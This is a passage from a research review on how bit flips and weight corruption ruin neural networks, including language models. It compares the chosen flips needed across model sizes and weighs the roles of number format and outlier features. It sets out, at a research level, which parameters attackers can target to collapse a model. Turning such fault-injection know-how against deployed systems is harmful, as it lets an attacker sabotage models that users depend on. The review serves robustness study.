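Neither column shows a steady trend with size, while the change of format lowers the count at every size. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3, no single flip among the integer weights was enough to ruin the model, which failed on MMLU only after five. But quantised models usually keep a small share of their parameters in a higher-precision format, and when Guo and colleagues allowed flips there too, one flip was again enough to ruin every model.

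The parameters kept in high precision can account for most of the vulnerability. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) compared single random bit flips in these parameters with flips in the 8-bit weights. In ResNet18, a flip in the high-precision group reduced accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while the median loss from a flip in the 8-bit weights was zero. The 8-bit weights hold up to 99.8% of the parameter bits in the image classifiers they tested, so a flip at a random place in memory usually does no harm.

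The same study tested ten models, from a speech classifier with 22,600 parameters to a language model with 3.8 billion, almost 170,000 times as many. In simulations that let the attacker place faults freely, at least 81.5% of the attacks on each model reduced it to guessing. The median number of flips in successful attacks was at most 24 for every model, including the largest.

Galil and colleagues report the most striking result for a large model. They flipped the signs of chosen weights in three language models and tested the models on 50 competition mathematics problems. The table gives the smallest number of chosen flips that removed at least 90% of a model's accuracy, and the effect of random sign flips.

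| Model | Parameters | Original accuracy | Chosen flips needed | Accuracy after random flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 86% | 4 | 80% after 100 flips |
| Nemotron Nano | 8 billion | 94% | 17 | 92% after 100 flips |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 78% | 2 | 70% after 27 flips |

Two sign flips cut the 30-billion-parameter model's score from 78% to zero and left it repeating a single sentence. This is weak evidence that larger models are more fragile, because the 8-billion-parameter model was the hardest to ruin and the 30-billion-parameter model is the only mixture-of-experts model of the three. It activates only about 3 billion parameters per token, fewer than Qwen3-4B, which makes it the smallest of the three by active parameters.

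The two flipped weights were in different experts. Galil and colleagues think the damage spreads through attention, because later tokens draw on the faulty results from prompt tokens that a corrupted expert has processed. This qualifies the earlier suggestion that the activated parameter count might be the relevant one for a short answer, since an expert can affect a token that never passes through it. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small set of experts is pivotal in many open models of this kind. The fragility of the 30-billion-parameter model may therefore come from its architecture.

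Number format also matters in these three models. Flipping a single chosen exponent bit reduced each model's accuracy to zero. In the 30-billion-parameter model, flipping even one random exponent bit reduced accuracy to 6%.

### Outlier features

Changing one weight can matter so much because the weight may multiply a large input. If a weight changes by Δw and its input is x, the layer's output changes by x·Δw. Language models' internal vectors often have a few positions, or channels, where the values are far larger than elsewhere. These channels, called outlier features, amplify any error in the weights that multiply them.

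Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, traced failures in the 125-million-parameter model OPT-125M to weights applied to a channel whose values reached about 6, while those of neighbouring channels mostly stayed within 0.2 of zero. The same change to a weight could therefore do about 30 times as much damage in that channel as in its neighbours. They also examined one bit flip that ruined the model in each of two 7-billion-parameter models, and both flips involved the most extreme channel in their layer.

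If scale caused outlier features, those features would provide a mechanism for Chen et al.'s claim. Dettmers and colleagues, whom Subramanian and colleagues credit with first documenting these features, argued in 2022 that scale did cause them. They found outliers in about a quarter of the layers of small models and in every layer of models with about 6.7 billion parameters or more. They also noted that outliers spread more gradually when plotted against perplexity than against size, which already suggested that parameter count was only part of the cause.

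In 2023, Ahmadian and colleagues disputed the role of scale, arguing that outliers depend on pre-training choices such as the strength of weight decay and the number format used for calculations. With a suitable recipe, they trained models of 410 million to 52 billion parameters that lost little performance when rounded to 8 bits. So large models need not have outliers severe enough to make rounding harmful.

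More recent measurements also fit an explanation based on training or architecture. In the channels behind the ruinous bit flips that Liu and Chen examined, the largest value was 7.8 in OPT-125M, 9.4 in Llama-2-7B and 141 in Qwen2.5-7B. The values for the two 7-billion-parameter models differ by a factor of 15, while Llama-2-7B's is close to that of OPT-125M, which has less than a fiftieth as many parameters. However, three channels from three differently trained models can't show the effect of increasing size under a fixed training recipe. The strong version of the scale hypothesis, that large models inevitably have harmful outliers, looks wrong, but common training recipes may still produce more of them at larger sizes.

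Liu and Chen also changed the outliers while keeping the parameter count fixed. They rewrote the linear layers of eight models to spread each extreme channel's contribution over many channels. Apart from rounding, each rewritten model computes the same function as the original. Before the change, between 2 and 18 chosen bit flips raised each model's perplexity above 100. Afterwards, OPT-125M withstood 78 flips, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters withstood 98, and the other six withstood all 100 flips in the test.

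This is another case of the problem Dinh and colleagues raised, in which two sets of weights give the same answers but differ greatly in fragility. Size may also help once the outliers are gone. When the outliers were spread by another method, the three models below 1 billion parameters failed after 40, 43 and 80 flips, while all five with 1 billion or more survived 100. But the search may have been less effective on the larger models.

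### The same count or the same share of bits

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, conclude that smaller language models are more vulnerable to bit flips. They flipped the same number of bits in each of several models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. After 5,000 flips, the smallest model scored 4.8% and the largest 58.4%. But 5,000 flips are a much larger share of a small model's bits. The table adds that share, assuming 16 bits per weight. The relative shares would be the same if all the models used another format.

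| Parameters | Flips | Share of all bits | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 5,000 | 1 in 4.8 million | 4.8% |
| 7 billion | 5,000 | 1 in 22 million | 15.3% |
| 7 billion | 500 | 1 in 224 million | 40.7% |
| 70 billion | 5,000 | 1 in 224 million | 58.4% |

The 70-billion-parameter model scores 43 points higher than the 7-billion-parameter one after the same number of bit flips, but only 18 points higher when the same share of bits is flipped, and some of that 18-point lead may have existed before the attack. The smallest model can't be compared by share, because matching its share would take about 233,000 flips in the largest model, and Yan and colleagues stopped at 10,000.

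Their main text doesn't make clear whether the 5,000 flips were random or chosen. Random flips among integer weights would probably do much less harm. Liu and Chen flipped about 860,000 random bits in a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, and its perplexity stayed below 100 in 998 of 1,000 trials. The 5,000 flips ruined a model three times as large, so they were probably either chosen or fell partly on floating-point numbers. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about random faults and isn't a clean test of the worst case.

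Liu and Chen made a clearer comparison by flipping each bit of the 8-bit weights at random with probability 0.0003 at every model size. They counted a trial as a failure if perplexity rose above 100. When they examined representative failures, they found that a single flipped bit could reproduce the collapse. If every failure came from one such critical bit, the failure rate would give a rough estimate of how many of these bits a model contains:

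critical bits ≈ −ln(1 − failure rate) / 0.0003

| Model | Failed trials | Estimated critical bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-125M | 26 of 500 | 178 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 of 1,000 | 7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 of 1,000 | 3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 of 1,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 of 1,000 | 115 |

The larger Qwen model failed 17 times as often as the smaller one but has about 18 times as many bits, so one random flip has about the same estimated chance of ruining either model, 1 in 450 million. This resembles the constant share of vulnerable parameters that Hong and colleagues found in image classifiers. The two Llama models failed equally often, so a single random flip would be less dangerous in the larger one. Three of the models failed only once or twice, so these estimates could easily be several times too high or too low. But the smallest model has the most critical bits, so parameter count can't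 be the main cause of the differences.

The Qwen result can be consistent with the earlier finding that larger Qwen2.5 models tolerate more Gaussian noise, because the two tests change the weights differently. Gaussian noise changes every weight a little, and the effects mostly average out, whereas bit flips change a few weights a lot. A model can therefore do well in the typical bit-flip trial and still fail badly when a flip lands on a critical bit.

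The realistic number of changed weights or bits depends on the cause of the damage. Natural memory errors occur at some rate per bit, so a larger model has more of them. An attacker who can alter only a handful of bits is limited to that number whatever the model's size. Researchers who remove weights often remove a fixed share. For instance, one group reported at the 2026 computational-linguistics conference EACL that removing a selected 1% of the weights did more harm than removing 5% at random, in models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. In a 13-billion-parameter model, 1% is 130 million weights. Datta and colleagues caused collapse by removing at most two weights per million. Both results show how much the choice of weights matters, but neither isolates the effect of size.

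Attacks that change a fixed number of bits can now show little about the effect of model size, because flipping one bit is already enough to ruin models with 1.7 billion and 14 billion parameters. To find out which is more fragile, researchers would have to limit how far that one weight may move and see which model fails first. The present results confirm that a small harmful change exists in models of very different sizes, but they don't show that more parameters make it worse. The evidence that number format and outlier features matter is much stronger, because changing either one made the same model far harder to ruin with its parameter count held fixed.
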